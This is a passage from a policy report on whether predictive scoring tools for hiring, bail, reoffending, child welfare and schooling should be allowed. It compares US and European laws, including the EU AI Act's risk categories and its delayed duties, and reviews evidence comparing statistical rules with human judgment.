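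Some of the Act's exceptions fit that finding. A private employer investigating a specific loss, such as a theft, may ask an employee to take a polygraph test if the employee had access to the property and the employer reasonably suspects the employee, but it may not dismiss the employee on the result alone. Others reflect the employer's interests. Security firms and companies that handle controlled drugs may test some applicants, and the Act does not apply to government employers.

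Screening government staff for spies is especially hard because so few of them are spies. In *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), the National Research Council, a scientific advisory body, considered a hypothetical group of 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies, and a test with an AUC of 0.90. That is higher than the AUC of any hiring or reoffending tool described earlier except one of the Mexican models. If the test were set to catch eight of the spies, it would also flag 1,598 innocent people. A stricter threshold would reduce that number to 39, but the test would then catch only two spies. Congress banned the use of polygraphs on shop assistants but left their use in screening government staff legal.

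The Act's definition of a lie detector includes similar devices that give an opinion on someone's honesty, so it might cover some AI tools. Massachusetts has its own ban, and a job applicant there sued the pharmacy chain CVS, alleging that a HireVue video interview scored his integrity. In February 2024, a federal judge allowed the case to proceed.

### How the laws compare

| Law | Trigger | Standard | Who must prove it | Consequence of failure |
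|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title VII and the Uniform Guidelines (US) | A practice has a disparate impact | Job-related, usually shown by validation | Employer, once a worker shows the impact | Employer is liable |
| Federal hiring rules (US) | Any employment practice of a federal agency | Rational link with performance, based on job analysis | Agency | Applicant can appeal |
| Regulation B (US) | Lender wants to score age | Sound statistics, periodic revalidation | Lender | Lender may not score age |
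| Section 31 (Germany) | Score used for a contract decision | Each kind of data proven relevant | User of the score | Use of the score is unlawful |
| Labour Code (France) | Any recruitment method | Relevant to its purpose | Not specified | Candidate can sue |
| *Ewert* (Canada) | Prison service uses information about a prisoner | All reasonable steps to ensure accuracy | Prison service | Court declares a breach |
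| *Loomis* (Wisconsin) | COMPAS score in a sentencing report | Written warnings, limited use | Nobody | Defendant can challenge the sentence |
| First Step Act (US) | Every year | Statistical validation | Attorney general | None stated |
| Regulation 2017/746 (EU) | Sale of a diagnostic test | Scientific validity, analytical and clinical performance | Manufacturer | Test may not go on sale |
| FTC Act (US) | Vendor makes a claim | Evidence for the claim | FTC must show the claim was unsupported | Order against the claim |
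| Polygraph Act (US) | Private employer uses a lie detector | None, because Congress banned most uses | Nobody | Fines and lawsuits |

The EU's regulation on diagnostic tests comes closest to a predictability screen. For all such tests, it requires manufacturers to prove before sale that the measurement is linked to the condition, separately from proving the quality of the device. A regulator could use the same structure for software that forecasts job performance or reoffending. The comparison is weaker for outcomes such as a child's removal from home, because the agency that reads the score also helps decide whether they happen.

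Of these laws, the polygraph act comes closest to an outright ban on a task that nobody can do well. It also shows how far such a ban can depart from the evidence, because Congress exempted the government, allowing it to use polygraphs for general screening, the use that research supported least.

Regulation B has the most useful detail on maintaining a score, because it requires recent data, validation on the lender's own customers and periodic revalidation. Title VII has the widest reach in hiring and is the only law in the table that makes a court consider whether a less harmful alternative would work as well. But it requires proof only after a disparity appears, and the federal agency that enforces it has stopped looking for disparities.

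None of these laws requires a score to reach a stated accuracy or to predict better than a simple baseline. Lawmakers have left those judgements to courts, independent reviewers and the companies themselves.

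## Where does predictability enter the EU AI Act's risk categories?

The EU AI Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), sorts AI systems by what people use them for, and how well a system can predict its target hardly affects the sorting. Doubts about validity helped to produce one of the Act's bans and reappear in the duties on makers of high-risk systems. Those duties will not apply before December 2027.

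The Act has four risk categories. Article 5 bans a short list of practices, such as exploiting people's age or disability to distort their behaviour. High-risk systems may go on sale only after their providers (the companies that develop them or sell them under their own name) meet a set of requirements. For a third group, which includes chatbots and software that makes deepfakes, the main duty is to tell people they are dealing with AI. Other systems, such as spam filters, face almost no new duties. Separate rules cover general-purpose models.

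A system can be high-risk because it is part of a product that EU safety law already regulates, or because its use appears in Annex III. The annex lists uses within eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explains that hiring software is on the list because recruitment is the main way into the labour market and employers know far more than applicants do. Neither reason depends on whether software can predict job performance.

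According to the draft, whether a system falls under Annex III depends only on its intended purpose. A hiring tool with an AUC of 0.85 and one that scores applicants at random are both high-risk if their makers sell them for evaluating candidates. Providers can claim an exemption for minor tasks, such as converting file formats, but not for any system that profiles people. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate someone, so tools that forecast an individual's behaviour can't use the exemption.

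### How a use joins the list

Under Article 7, the Commission can add a use to Annex III without new legislation. The use must fall within one of the annex's eight areas and pose at least as much risk as the uses already listed. The Commission must consider eleven criteria in judging the risk. Four concern the system: its purpose, how widely people use it, what data it processes, and how autonomously it acts and whether a human can override it. Five concern harm: what the system has already caused or seems likely to cause, how severe and widespread the harm could be, whether the people affected can opt out, whether they are in a weak position, and how easily the outcome can be reversed. The other two are how large and likely the system's benefits are, and what protection existing EU law provides.

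Under the criterion on benefits, the Commission could count low accuracy against a system, since a system that cannot predict its target is unlikely to benefit anyone. Predictability could also matter under the Act's definition of risk, which combines the probability of harm with its severity. For example, if an agency investigated everyone a tool flagged, the tool's error rate would determine how many people the agency investigated needlessly.

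Article 7 only covers whether a use joins the high-risk list. If nobody can predict an outcome, listing the use would make providers test and document their systems without making the outcome easier to predict. The Commission also can't use Article 7 to ban a use, because changing the bans in Article 5 takes new legislation.

### Inferring emotions

Doubts about validity shaped the Act most clearly in its ban on AI that infers people's emotions at work or in education. In recital 44 of the preamble, lawmakers cite "serious concerns about the scientific basis" of such systems, because people express emotions differently across cultures and situations. They name limited reliability, lack of specificity and limited generalisability as shortcomings.

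The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues had reached the same three conclusions in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019), a review of research on whether faces reveal emotions. Reliability, which corresponds to recall, is how often people who feel an emotion make the expected face. Specificity is whether they make that face only when they feel it. Generalisability is whether a finding holds in other cultures and situations.

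Barrett has said that people scowl less than 30% of the time when they are angry. Suppose employees are angry in 100 of 1,000 recorded moments and scowl in 30 of those. Suppose they also scowl in 45 of the other 900, perhaps because they are concentrating. Software that detected scowls perfectly and reported each one as anger would be right in 30 of its 75 reports, a precision of 40% that better cameras would not improve.

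Other researchers see more regularity. In *Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide* (2021), Alan Cowen, Dacher Keltner and colleagues used neural networks to analyse 6 million videos from 144 countries. The links between expressions and contexts, such as weddings or sporting events, were about 70% the same across 12 regions of the world. This is good evidence that expressions are not arbitrary, but it concerns averages over millions of videos, whereas an employer would be judging one person's feelings in one meeting.

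Recital 44 justifies the ban on emotion recognition at work and in education partly by doubts about the science, but it also cites the imbalance of power in those settings and the intrusiveness of the technology. The lawmakers allowed the same technology where they thought those last two concerns were weaker. For example, a shop may use a system that reads its customers' emotions from their faces, but the system is high-risk, so its provider must meet the Act's requirements and the shop must tell the customers.

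The Commission's February 2025 guidelines on all the Article 5 bans are non-binding (Pingen, 2025, *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*). Under their broad definition of the workplace, the ban on inferring emotions at work also protects job applicants. But it covers only inferences from biometric data, such as faces, voices or typing patterns. Software that infers an applicant's enthusiasm from a written transcript falls outside the ban, although it may be no more valid than software that uses biometric data. HireVue's main products now score transcripts, so they would be high-risk rather than illegal. The ban also has an exception for medical and safety uses.

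### Predicting crime from a profile

Article 5 also bans AI that predicts whether someone will commit a crime solely from profiling or from assessing their personality traits and characteristics. Recital 42 bases the ban on the presumption of innocence, under which the authorities should judge people on what they have done. It lists nationality, number of children, level of debt and type of car as examples of characteristics that should not be enough for such a judgment. This objection would apply even if the predictions were accurate.

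The 2025 guidelines add a reason more closely related to predictability. They warn that forecasts based on past crime records may reinforce biases and overlook important circumstances missing from the data, like those Lundberg and colleagues found in their interviews.

The word "solely" narrows the ban considerably. Police may use AI to support a human assessment that already rests on objective, verifiable facts linking the person to a crime. The ban also does not cover forecasts about places, or customs software that assesses goods using known trafficking routes.

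The European Commission treats an arrest or conviction as enough to take a tool outside the ban. Under its draft guidelines, a tool that scores young suspects after police detain them is high-risk, as are tools for probation officers, prisons and criminal courts. This reading of the text is reasonable, but the verifiable facts concern a past offence, and the score predicts a future one. A forecast that a convicted burglar will commit a violent crime may still be wrong, as most of PATTERN's flags for violence were.

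The table sets out how the Act and the Commission's guidelines treat several uses whose validity is open to question.

| Use | Category |
|---|---|
| Inferring an employee's or applicant's emotions from face or voice | Banned, except for medical or safety reasons |
| Inferring a customer's emotions from face or voice | High-risk, with a duty to tell the customer |
| Judging from facial movements whether a suspect is lying to police | High-risk |
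| Scoring the transcript of a job interview | High-risk |
| Predicting a person's crimes solely from a profile | Banned |
| Predicting reoffending after an arrest or conviction | High-risk |
| Predicting where burglaries will happen, without profiling anyone | Not listed |

The third row is the hardest to reconcile with recital 44. The draft guidelines say that AI lie detectors for police may analyse tiny facial movements, voice stress or eye movements. The Act bans AI that infers a worker's anger from facial expressions, but it does not ban AI that infers a suspect's dishonesty from them, although national law may.

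### Where the three cases fall

Hiring tools are clearly on the list. The draft guidelines' examples include software that scores answers in an online assessment and software that gives applicants a score or a label such as "high fit", which resembles Eightfold's product. A recruiter's freedom to overrule the score does not change the classification, because the system's purpose stays the same.

Reoffending tools are also listed when police, prisons, probation services or courts use them, but some may not count as AI under the Act, which covers systems that infer from their inputs how to produce an output. The Commission also published guidelines on this definition in February 2025, as Covington's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) notes. They exclude simple prediction systems whose performance a basic statistical rule can match, such as software that forecasts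 next week's sales from the past average.

Read literally, that exclusion would do the opposite of a predictability screen, because a tool could escape the Act by predicting no better than a simple baseline. A provider could argue that COMPAS is not AI because a formula using two facts does about as well. The Commission almost certainly did not intend this, since its examples are mostly simple averages and its later draft lists court risk tools as high-risk. Still, an agency that adds up points by hand from a fixed table, as a clerk could do for the PSA, has a strong argument that the Act does not apply.

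Child-welfare scoring is the hardest to place, because no entry in Annex III mentions child protection. The closest entry covers systems that public authorities use to evaluate people's eligibility for essential public assistance benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. The draft guidelines give social assistance, housing support and childcare as examples of these services, and classify software that decides who gets scarce home-care hours as high-risk. An agency's use of scores to ration family support would therefore probably fall under this entry.

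The Allegheny tool, by contrast, helps staff decide whether to investigate a family that has not applied for anything. A provider could argue that the entry doesn't cover it, because the draft excludes software that identifies people in need of preventive care, provided nobody uses it to restrict access to that care. An opponent could reply that the draft treats fraud-detection software as high-risk even if it only refers a benefit claim to a human investigator. But in that case the person has a benefit to lose, which fits the entry's wording better. Annex III also covers tools that assess someone's risk of becoming a victim of crime, but only if they are for law enforcement.

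A child-welfare tool could also be illegal. Article 5 bans social scoring, which is rating people over time on their behaviour or personal characteristics and then treating them badly in an unrelated setting or out of proportion to what they did. One example in the 2025 guidelines is an agency that scores families to find children at risk, using parents' unemployment and mental health as well as their behaviour in other settings. It then removes children even for minor lapses, such as missed medical appointments or traffic fines. Allegheny's tool also combines records from several public bodies, but investigators do not see the score, and a court decides on removal. So child-welfare software could fall into any of three categories, depending on the data it uses and what the agency does with the score.

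### What providers of high-risk systems must show

Several requirements concern validity, though none uses the word in this report's sense.

| Articles | What the provider must do | What the Act leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Test the system before sale against metrics and thresholds chosen in advance | Which metrics, and how high the thresholds should be |
| 10 | Record what the data are supposed to measure, and use relevant and sufficiently representative data | How to show that the target matches the construct |
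| 13 and 15 | Achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and declare it in the instructions | What level is appropriate, and compared with what |
| 14 | Design the system so that a person can understand its limits and override it | Whether that person can tell when the score is wrong |
| 43 | Check that the system meets the requirements | For seven of the eight areas, the provider does this itself |

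Article 10 comes closest to distinguishing the target from the construct. A company that trains a reoffending tool on arrests must write down its assumption that arrests represent crimes. It doesn't need separate evidence of that link, whereas the maker of a diagnostic test would under the EU regulation described earlier. The requirement for representative data is stricter, and would have given the Dutch probation service grounds to question a formula fitted to Swedish prisoners.

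Human oversight helps only if the person knows something that the system doesn't take into account. Allegheny's screeners apparently had such knowledge during the glitch. But Lin and colleagues' participants predicted violent crime less accurately than COMPAS, so an overseer may make a weak forecast worse.

Providers check their own systems, without outside review, in every Annex III area except biometrics, where an independent body is sometimes involved. They must justify their choice of metrics in technical documentation, but only the authorities can demand to see it. Buyers get instructions that state the declared accuracy. Providers of hiring tools must also enter these instructions in a public EU database, but providers of law-enforcement tools need not. Outsiders will therefore be able to compare the declared accuracy of hiring tools but not of tools that predict reoffending.

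### Could a provider sell a poor predictor and admit it?

Suppose a European company sells prisons a tool exactly as accurate as PATTERN's violent version for men. The company sets a minimum AUC of 0.70 before testing, the tool passes with 0.77, and the company declares that score. No article of the Act requires the company to compare the tool with a formula that uses only two facts. The Act's articles also don't mention precision, so the company might not tell prisons that about two-thirds of the men the tool flags will not be arrested for violence.

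The company could defend its tool using the Act's text. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which recital 74 ties to the system's purpose and the state of the art. If nobody can predict violent crime well, a tool with low accuracy can match the state of the art and so look appropriate. Article 9 also limits risk management to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design or technical information. Better design can't remove irreducible error, so informing the buyer may be all that the Act requires.

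There are also good arguments against the company. The thresholds must suit the system's purpose, and the provider must judge that the remaining risk is acceptable, so an authority could object that an AUC of 0.70 is too low a standard for keeping someone in prison. The European Commission says the requirements ensure that systems "perform accurately and as intended". Article 82 also lets a national authority order changes to a system, or have it taken off the market, if the system meets every requirement but still endangers people's rights.

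The reading therefore probably holds for a weak predictor but not for one that does no better than chance. A system sold to identify future violent offenders would fail its stated purpose if it performed at chance. A company that claimed only to rank prisoners by risk would have a good case if its system did so modestly well and it declared its accuracy figures. Modest claims are easier to defend under the Act because authorities judge accuracy against the purpose the provider defines. Nobody has tested either argument in court, since the duties are not yet in force.

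### The delay and the missing accuracy standard

The duties for Annex III systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. In July, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act to postpone them to 2 December 2027 and the duties for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. The preamble attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow preparation by national governments, which made compliance more burdensome than expected.

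The same regulation added two bans to Article 5, on AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent and on AI that makes child sexual abuse material. Both have applied since 2 December 2026. Lawmakers justified them by the harm to victims. A predictability screen would not have caught software that undresses people in photographs, because that software does harm when it works as intended.

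The delay also helps providers of existing products. Under the Act, a high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin need not comply unless its design changes significantly. The 2024 text gave systems intended for public authorities until August 2030 to comply. A company that sells an employer a hiring tool in November 2027 could therefore avoid the accuracy requirements as long as it does not change the design significantly.

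The guidelines on high-risk classification are late too. The Commission published its draft on 19 May 2026, more than three months after the guidance was expected. The public had until 23 July to comment, according to the Commission's help page, *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*. There is no formal timetable for adoption, according to *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, a guide by the German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, and the final version will not bind the courts.

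Technical standards matter more to predictability because they could define "appropriate" accuracy. The Act presumes that a system built to an officially recognised European standard meets the requirements it covers. The Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write such standards in May 2023. They missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026. By that update, they had published one standard, on how providers should manage quality.

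In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted exceptional measures to finish the standards by the end of 2026, including a small group to complete the six most delayed drafts. Work on accuracy has moved more slowly than work on some other topics. In May 2025, *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project page of the German standards body DIN, listed accuracy and robustness as one part of a planned standard. According to DIN, accuracy became a separate project on 4 August 2026, less than 16 months before the first high-risk duties begin.

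A finished accuracy standard may not settle much about prediction. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes the draft as terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance that are not specific to any sector. Such a document could include guidance to test on new people or compare a model with a baseline, but it is unlikely to specify how accurate a forecast of job performance must be. More specialised standards are in progress. A July 2026 list in Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), from Luxembourg's standards office, includes evaluation methods for computer vision and language processing, but none of its titles mentions forecasts about individuals.

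Committees that include industry experts write these standards, so what counts as accurate enough may depend on discussions that outsiders can't follow. In November 2026, the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the process more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

### Wider bans and lighter duties

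In a joint opinion of June 2021, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor made the proposal closest to a predictability screen. They recommended banning AI systems "whose scientific validity is not proven", and gave the polygraph as an example. They also wanted to ban inferring emotions, except for purposes such as health and research. Lawmakers kept AI polygraphs for police and border authorities on the high-risk list.

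In March 2022, more than 40 civil society groups, including Fair Trials and European Digital Rights, called for a ban on predictive systems in policing and criminal justice. They argued mainly that these systems discriminate and undermine the presumption of innocence. In June 2023, the European Parliament voted to ban predictive policing based on profiling, location or past criminal behaviour. It also voted to ban emotion recognition in policing, border control, work and education. National governments wanted to leave the police more freedom, and of these bans the final text kept only those on predictions made solely from a profile and on inferring emotions at work and in education.

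Companies wanted the Act to impose fewer duties or to impose them later. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no exemption for minor tasks within Annex III, and the Parliament and governments added one during the negotiations. In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and ASML, asked for a two-year pause, arguing that the rules were unclear and overlapped. In September 2025, Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister who had advised the Commission on competitiveness, called for a pause on the high-risk rules until their drawbacks were better understood.

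The companies' complaint is partly justified on accuracy, because a provider can't know whether an AUC of 0.70 is appropriate until a standard, a regulator or a court decides. But a pause leaves applicants and prisoners without even a declared error rate. In November 2026, civil society groups urged EU leaders to support full enforcement of the Act, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

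## Is low accuracy a good reason to forbid a use?

Whether people are better off without a system that predicts badly depends on what replaces it. If a court stops using a risk score, a judge still has to decide whom to release, and the judge may predict worse than the score did. The EU's data protection authorities assumed that people are better off without such systems when they proposed banning AI without proven scientific validity.

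### Do people predict any better?

In his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, the psychologist Paul Meehl compared two ways of using the same facts about a person to predict one of a few possible outcomes, such as whether a prisoner will break parole. A clinician weighs the facts in their head, while a statistical rule combines them by a fixed formula based on past cases. Meehl concluded that the rule was seldom less accurate than the clinician and often more accurate.

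In *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, Recht (2025) describes a study from the 1920s, the earliest he found. The sociologist Ernest Burgess listed 21 facts about men seeking parole in Illinois and gave each man a point for every favourable one. One of the 68 men with at least 16 points committed another crime, as did 19 of the 25 with fewer than five. Burgess then compared his tally with the opinions of two prison psychiatrists. When the tally predicted success on parole, it was right 86% of the time, compared with 85% and 80% for the psychiatrists. When it predicted failure, it was right 51% of the time, compared with 30% and 51%. The psychiatrists could answer "uncertain", whereas the tally gave a prediction for everyone.

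*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) later pooled many such comparisons. Formulas were about 10% more accurate than clinicians on average. Depending on the analysis, formulas were clearly better in 33–47% of the studies and clinicians in 6–16%, with little difference in the rest. More experienced clinicians had no advantage, and clinicians did relatively worse when the information included an interview.

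Recht argues that this result follows almost automatically from judging predictions by their average score. Suppose 100 defendants have identical records and 30 of them will miss a court date. A rule that gives every defendant a 30% risk has an average squared error of 0.21. A judge with no insight, who puts half the defendants at 10% and half at 50%, has an average error of 0.25. The judge can beat the rule only by knowing something the records leave out.

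Meehl accepted that a clinician sometimes knows something that a formula misses. In his example, a formula correctly predicts that a professor goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays, but the clinician knows that the professor has just broken a leg. Meehl proposed counting how often clinicians are right when they make such exceptions, and ignoring the exceptions if they do no better than the formula. Recht thinks this is incomplete, because doctors and judges often consider benefits that no score records, and the person affected cares more about their own case than about the average.

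Doctors diagnosing patients do better in such comparisons. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015) found that rules were rarely superior to doctors' judgment, and that a rule that missed fewer cases usually raised more false alarms. Doctors may do better here because a diagnosis, unlike a parole decision, concerns something already present. Even for forecasts, better predictions may not lead to better decisions. *The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality* (2024) points out that psychologists have compared doctors with formulas only on risk assessment. Those comparisons can't establish that patients would do better if doctors had to follow treatment guidelines.

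### The New York bail study

The best-known modern evidence against human judgment comes from *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), by Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues. They studied defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013, 758,027 of whom came before a judge for a decision on release. New York law required judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would miss a court date. The researchers trained a model made of many decision trees to predict that risk from the defendant's age, current charge and criminal record.

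Nobody knows what detained defendants would have done if released, which is called the selective-labels problem. The researchers addressed it by comparing lenient and strict judges, who see similar defendants because a defendant's judge depends largely on who is working that day. In an earlier version of the paper (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017), stricter judges detained 13 percentage points more defendants than the most lenient fifth of judges did, and reduced missed court dates by 18.7%. If they had chosen the extra detainees in order of predicted risk, they could have achieved the same reduction by detaining only 6.3 points more. The researchers could check this against real outcomes because lenient judges had released similar defendants.

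The headline figures are larger and less certain. The researchers estimate that courts could have cut missed court dates by 24.7% without detaining more people, or detained 41.9% fewer people without more missed dates, if they had ranked all defendants by predicted risk. Either policy could also have reduced racial disparities. The researchers had to assume that detained defendants would have behaved like released defendants with similar records. The estimates are too optimistic if judges detained people for good reasons that are visible only in the courtroom, although the researchers got broadly similar results under fairly extreme assumptions about such reasons.

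Rambachan and Ludwig (2024), in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, tested the same records in a way more generous to judges. They asked whether any private information, combined with a preference for leniency towards, say, younger defendants, could explain the decisions of the 25 busiest judges. This could not explain the decisions of at least 20% of these judges, who treated high-risk and low-risk defendants too much alike. The test can still count a preference as an error if a judge cares about something missing from the data, such as a defendant's family. The cases also predate New York's 2019 bail reform.

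Both studies assume that courts follow the predictions exactly. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied a large mid-Atlantic city where judges see an algorithm's recommendation and may override it. The overrides increased missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%, compared with following the algorithm at the same release rate. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and the rest did better. In a survey, the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic facts such as race. The better judges gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, which the algorithm did not include, so a few judges do seem to notice relevant facts that the algorithm misses.

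This evidence is a strong objection to banning a bail score just because it is often wrong, since the ban would return the decision to judges who mostly predict worse. But it doesn't justify a complicated system if a simple rule does as well. In *Simple Rules for Complex Decisions*, Jung, Concannon and colleagues (2017) used 165,000 cases of non-violent offences from a large city to build a rule based on two facts, age and past missed court dates. A defendant aged 21 to 25 gets 6 points for age, and one missed court date adds another 6. The rule releases anyone with 10 points or fewer, so under it the court would require bail from this defendant.

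Jung and colleagues estimate that courts using the rule would release 84% of defendants without bail, compared with 69% under the judges, while the share missing a court date would rise only from 13.3% to 13.6%. A model using 64 facts did no better. In New York, the decision trees produced gains about 25% larger than those from a logistic regression, so a regression could have cut missed court dates by roughly 20% instead of 24.7%. A court could therefore get most of the benefit from a formula that defendants can check.

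The two-fact rule is also a predictive system, so a ban on everything below some fixed AUC might forbid it along with the complicated model. Comparing a system with both the current human decision and the best simple rule would avoid that mistake. A court that wants defendants to miss fewer dates could also send them reminders, which requires no prediction.

### When a weak prediction still pays

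Even a poor forecast can be useful if mistakes do little harm or there isn't enough help for everyone. Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025), in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, trained a model on German employment records to predict how long new jobseekers would stay out of work. Its R-squared was only 0.15, lower than the best team's score for school grades in the Fragile Families Challenge. But an employment office that could give extra support to 25% of jobseekers would reach 56% of those who stay unemployed for more than a year by using the model, compared with 25% by choosing at random.

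An office can reach more of these people by improving its predictions or by adding places. Perdomo compared the two options in a theoretical paper in 2024, and the German study adapts the method to programmes that try to find the worst-off. Let α be the share of people the office can support and β the share who count as worst-off. If outcomes and predictions follow bell curves, the share of the worst-off that the office reaches is:

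V = Φ₂(Φ⁻¹(α), Φ⁻¹(β); √R²) / β

Φ⁻¹ gives the cut-off below which a given share of a standard bell curve lies. Φ₂ is the chance that two bell-curve quantities with a correlation of √R² both fall below their cut-offs. Here, that is the chance that someone is among the worst-off and gets support.

Suppose 10,000 people register, the 1,500 who will be unemployed longest count as worst-off, and the office has 1,500 places.

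| Option | Places | Worst-off people reached |
|---|---|---|
| Choose at random | 1,500 | 225 |
| Use a model with an R-squared of 0.15 | 1,500 | about 480 |
| Improve the model to 0.25 | 1,500 | about 575 |
| Keep the model at 0.15 and add 1,000 places | 2,500 | about 700 |

The extra places reach about 220 more people, and the better model reaches about 95 more. The ratio of these gains, which Perdomo calls the prediction-access ratio, is about 2.3. The office should add places unless they cost more than about 2.3 times as much as improving the model.

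Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues prove that the ratio for small improvements is at least 1 under conditions common in public programmes, including an R-squared between 0.15 and 0.85 and no more places than worst-off people. Better prediction is most valuable when R-squared is close to 0 or close to 1. The first, weak model therefore helps a great deal, and in the example it more than doubles the number reached, but improving it further may be a poor use of money. In the German data, a decision tree that fits on one sheet of paper reached only 1–8% fewer of the worst-off than the full model.

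These calculations assume that supporting someone who doesn't need it does no harm. If the office in the example cut the benefits of the 1,500 people the first model selects instead of supporting them, about 1,020 would lose money because of a wrong prediction. Expanding the cuts to 2,500 people would raise that number to about 1,800. An agency can therefore make up for weak predictions by reaching more people when it offers help, but not when it imposes burdens.

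Scarcity also gives less reason to use a weak forecast when the decision imposes a burden. A job centre with 1,500 places has to choose who gets them, and any informative score beats a random choice. A court has no quota of people to detain, so it can respond to a weak forecast by releasing the defendant.

Some decisions can bring either help or a burden. An investigator who visits a family may arrange childcare or start the process of removing a child. The Larimer County trial is a reason not to ban scores that inform such decisions for low precision alone.

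### Accurate warnings in Wisconsin

A system can also predict well without helping anyone. From 2012, Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System estimated each pupil's chance of finishing high school on time. It used more than 40 facts, including test scores, family income and race, and labelled pupils low, moderate or high risk. Schools used the labels mainly to decide which new ninth graders, aged about 14, to help first.

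Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, checked the predictions for about 215,000 pupils. The AUC was 0.80, higher than PATTERN's, for predictions made more than four years ahead. Nearly 97% of low-risk pupils graduated on time, compared with 83% of moderate-risk and fewer than 70% of high-risk pupils. Overall, the scores underestimated pupils' chances of graduating on time, but they ranked pupils roughly correctly.

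To see whether the labels helped, the researchers compared pupils just on either side of a cut-off. These pupils were almost identical except that those on one side were labelled high-risk, so any jump in graduation at the cut-off is probably an effect of the label. Pupils labelled high-risk were 4.8 percentage points more likely to graduate than those labelled moderate-risk. However, only 1,888 pupils were close enough to the cut-off to include, and the 95% confidence interval runs from −2 to +11.6 points, so the label may have helped considerably or not at all.

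Trials of similar systems elsewhere were not much more encouraging. In one, the US Department of Education randomly chose about half of 73 schools in three Midwestern states to adopt a warning system. After a year, slightly fewer pupils in those schools were chronically absent, but the system had no effect on suspensions or low grades. A two-year trial in 41 schools had similar results.

Perdomo and colleagues then asked whether Wisconsin needed individual scores. They trained one model on all the facts and another only on facts about the pupil's school and district, such as size, budget and average test scores. Of the 11% of pupils the full model rated most at risk, 61% graduated on time, compared with 68% for the school-level model.

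If there are 10,000 pupils, each model picks 1,100. The full model is more accurate, since about 430 of its choices would not graduate on time, compared with about 350 of the school-level model's. But if help raises any struggling pupil's chance of graduating by 5 points, either list leads to 55 more graduates. The argument depends on help working equally well for both groups. If it works best for pupils at the highest risk, the individual scores regain some of their value. Perdomo and colleagues suspect that help works better for the school-level model's pupils, because they have better attendance and test scores and may need less help to graduate.

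School-level targeting overlooks struggling pupils in good schools. It works in Wisconsin because the districts are highly segregated, and five schools account for 10% of the state's dropouts. The researchers warn against applying the result to places such as New York City. But targeting schools also lets a state pay for smaller classes or better buildings, which can't be provided to a single pupil. Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that school-level data offer "a much more actionable way of improving graduation outcomes".

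In October 2023, the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction paused the system while it considered other tools. A regulator looking only at the system's AUC would have had no reason to object. Perdomo and colleagues conclude that schools can already find the pupils who need help, and that finding help that works is harder.

### Accurate but wrong to use

A system may be wrong to use even if it predicts well and acting on its scores achieves what the user wants, so predictability can't be sufficient for approval.

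One reason to forbid a use, whatever its accuracy, is desert, the idea that the state should punish people only for what they have done. Narayanan asks whether courts' use of COMPAS would be just if journalists had found no racial disparity in its errors. He describes detention based on risk as preventing future crimes instead of punishing past ones. Critics argue that a state that does this stops treating people as responsible agents who can choose to obey the law. Narayanan does not take a side. The EU's case against predicting crimes from a profile does not depend on accuracy either.

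This argument applies more strongly to some decisions than to others. Kleinberg and colleagues chose to study bail partly because the law bases the decision on a forecast. They warn against extending their result to sentencing, where judges also consider remorse, retribution and the need to deter others. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) argues for individual judgment where morally relevant facts are missing from the data. But it also cites findings that simple decision trees with a few cues can accurately reproduce judges' bail decisions, so judges may consider the individual less than defenders of their discretion suppose.

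Privacy is another reason. In the Dutch births contest, 91% of the people whom the best survey model predicted would have a child did have one. An employer with such a forecast could avoid hiring women who were likely to take maternity leave, and a more accurate forecast would make the discrimination more effective. Collecting the information can also be wrong in itself. Lundberg and colleagues' interviews suggest that better predictions of children's grades would require knowing about fights at home and a mother's illegal activities. Families might reasonably refuse to tell a school or a welfare agency these things, even if they would greatly improve the model.

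In *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022), the philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman argue that an arbitrary decision is usually not a moral wrong in itself. An employer who rejects someone for a silly reason leaves that person free to apply elsewhere. Arbitrary decisions become wrong when many organisations use the same algorithm, or different algorithms trained on the same data, because the same person may then be shut out everywhere without a good reason.

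Suppose ten employers each reject half of their applicants almost at random. If their decisions are independent, an applicant has about a 0.1% chance of ten rejections. If all ten use the same software, the chance is 50%. Each employer's accuracy is the same in both cases, so a regulator who tested the software at one firm would miss the difference.

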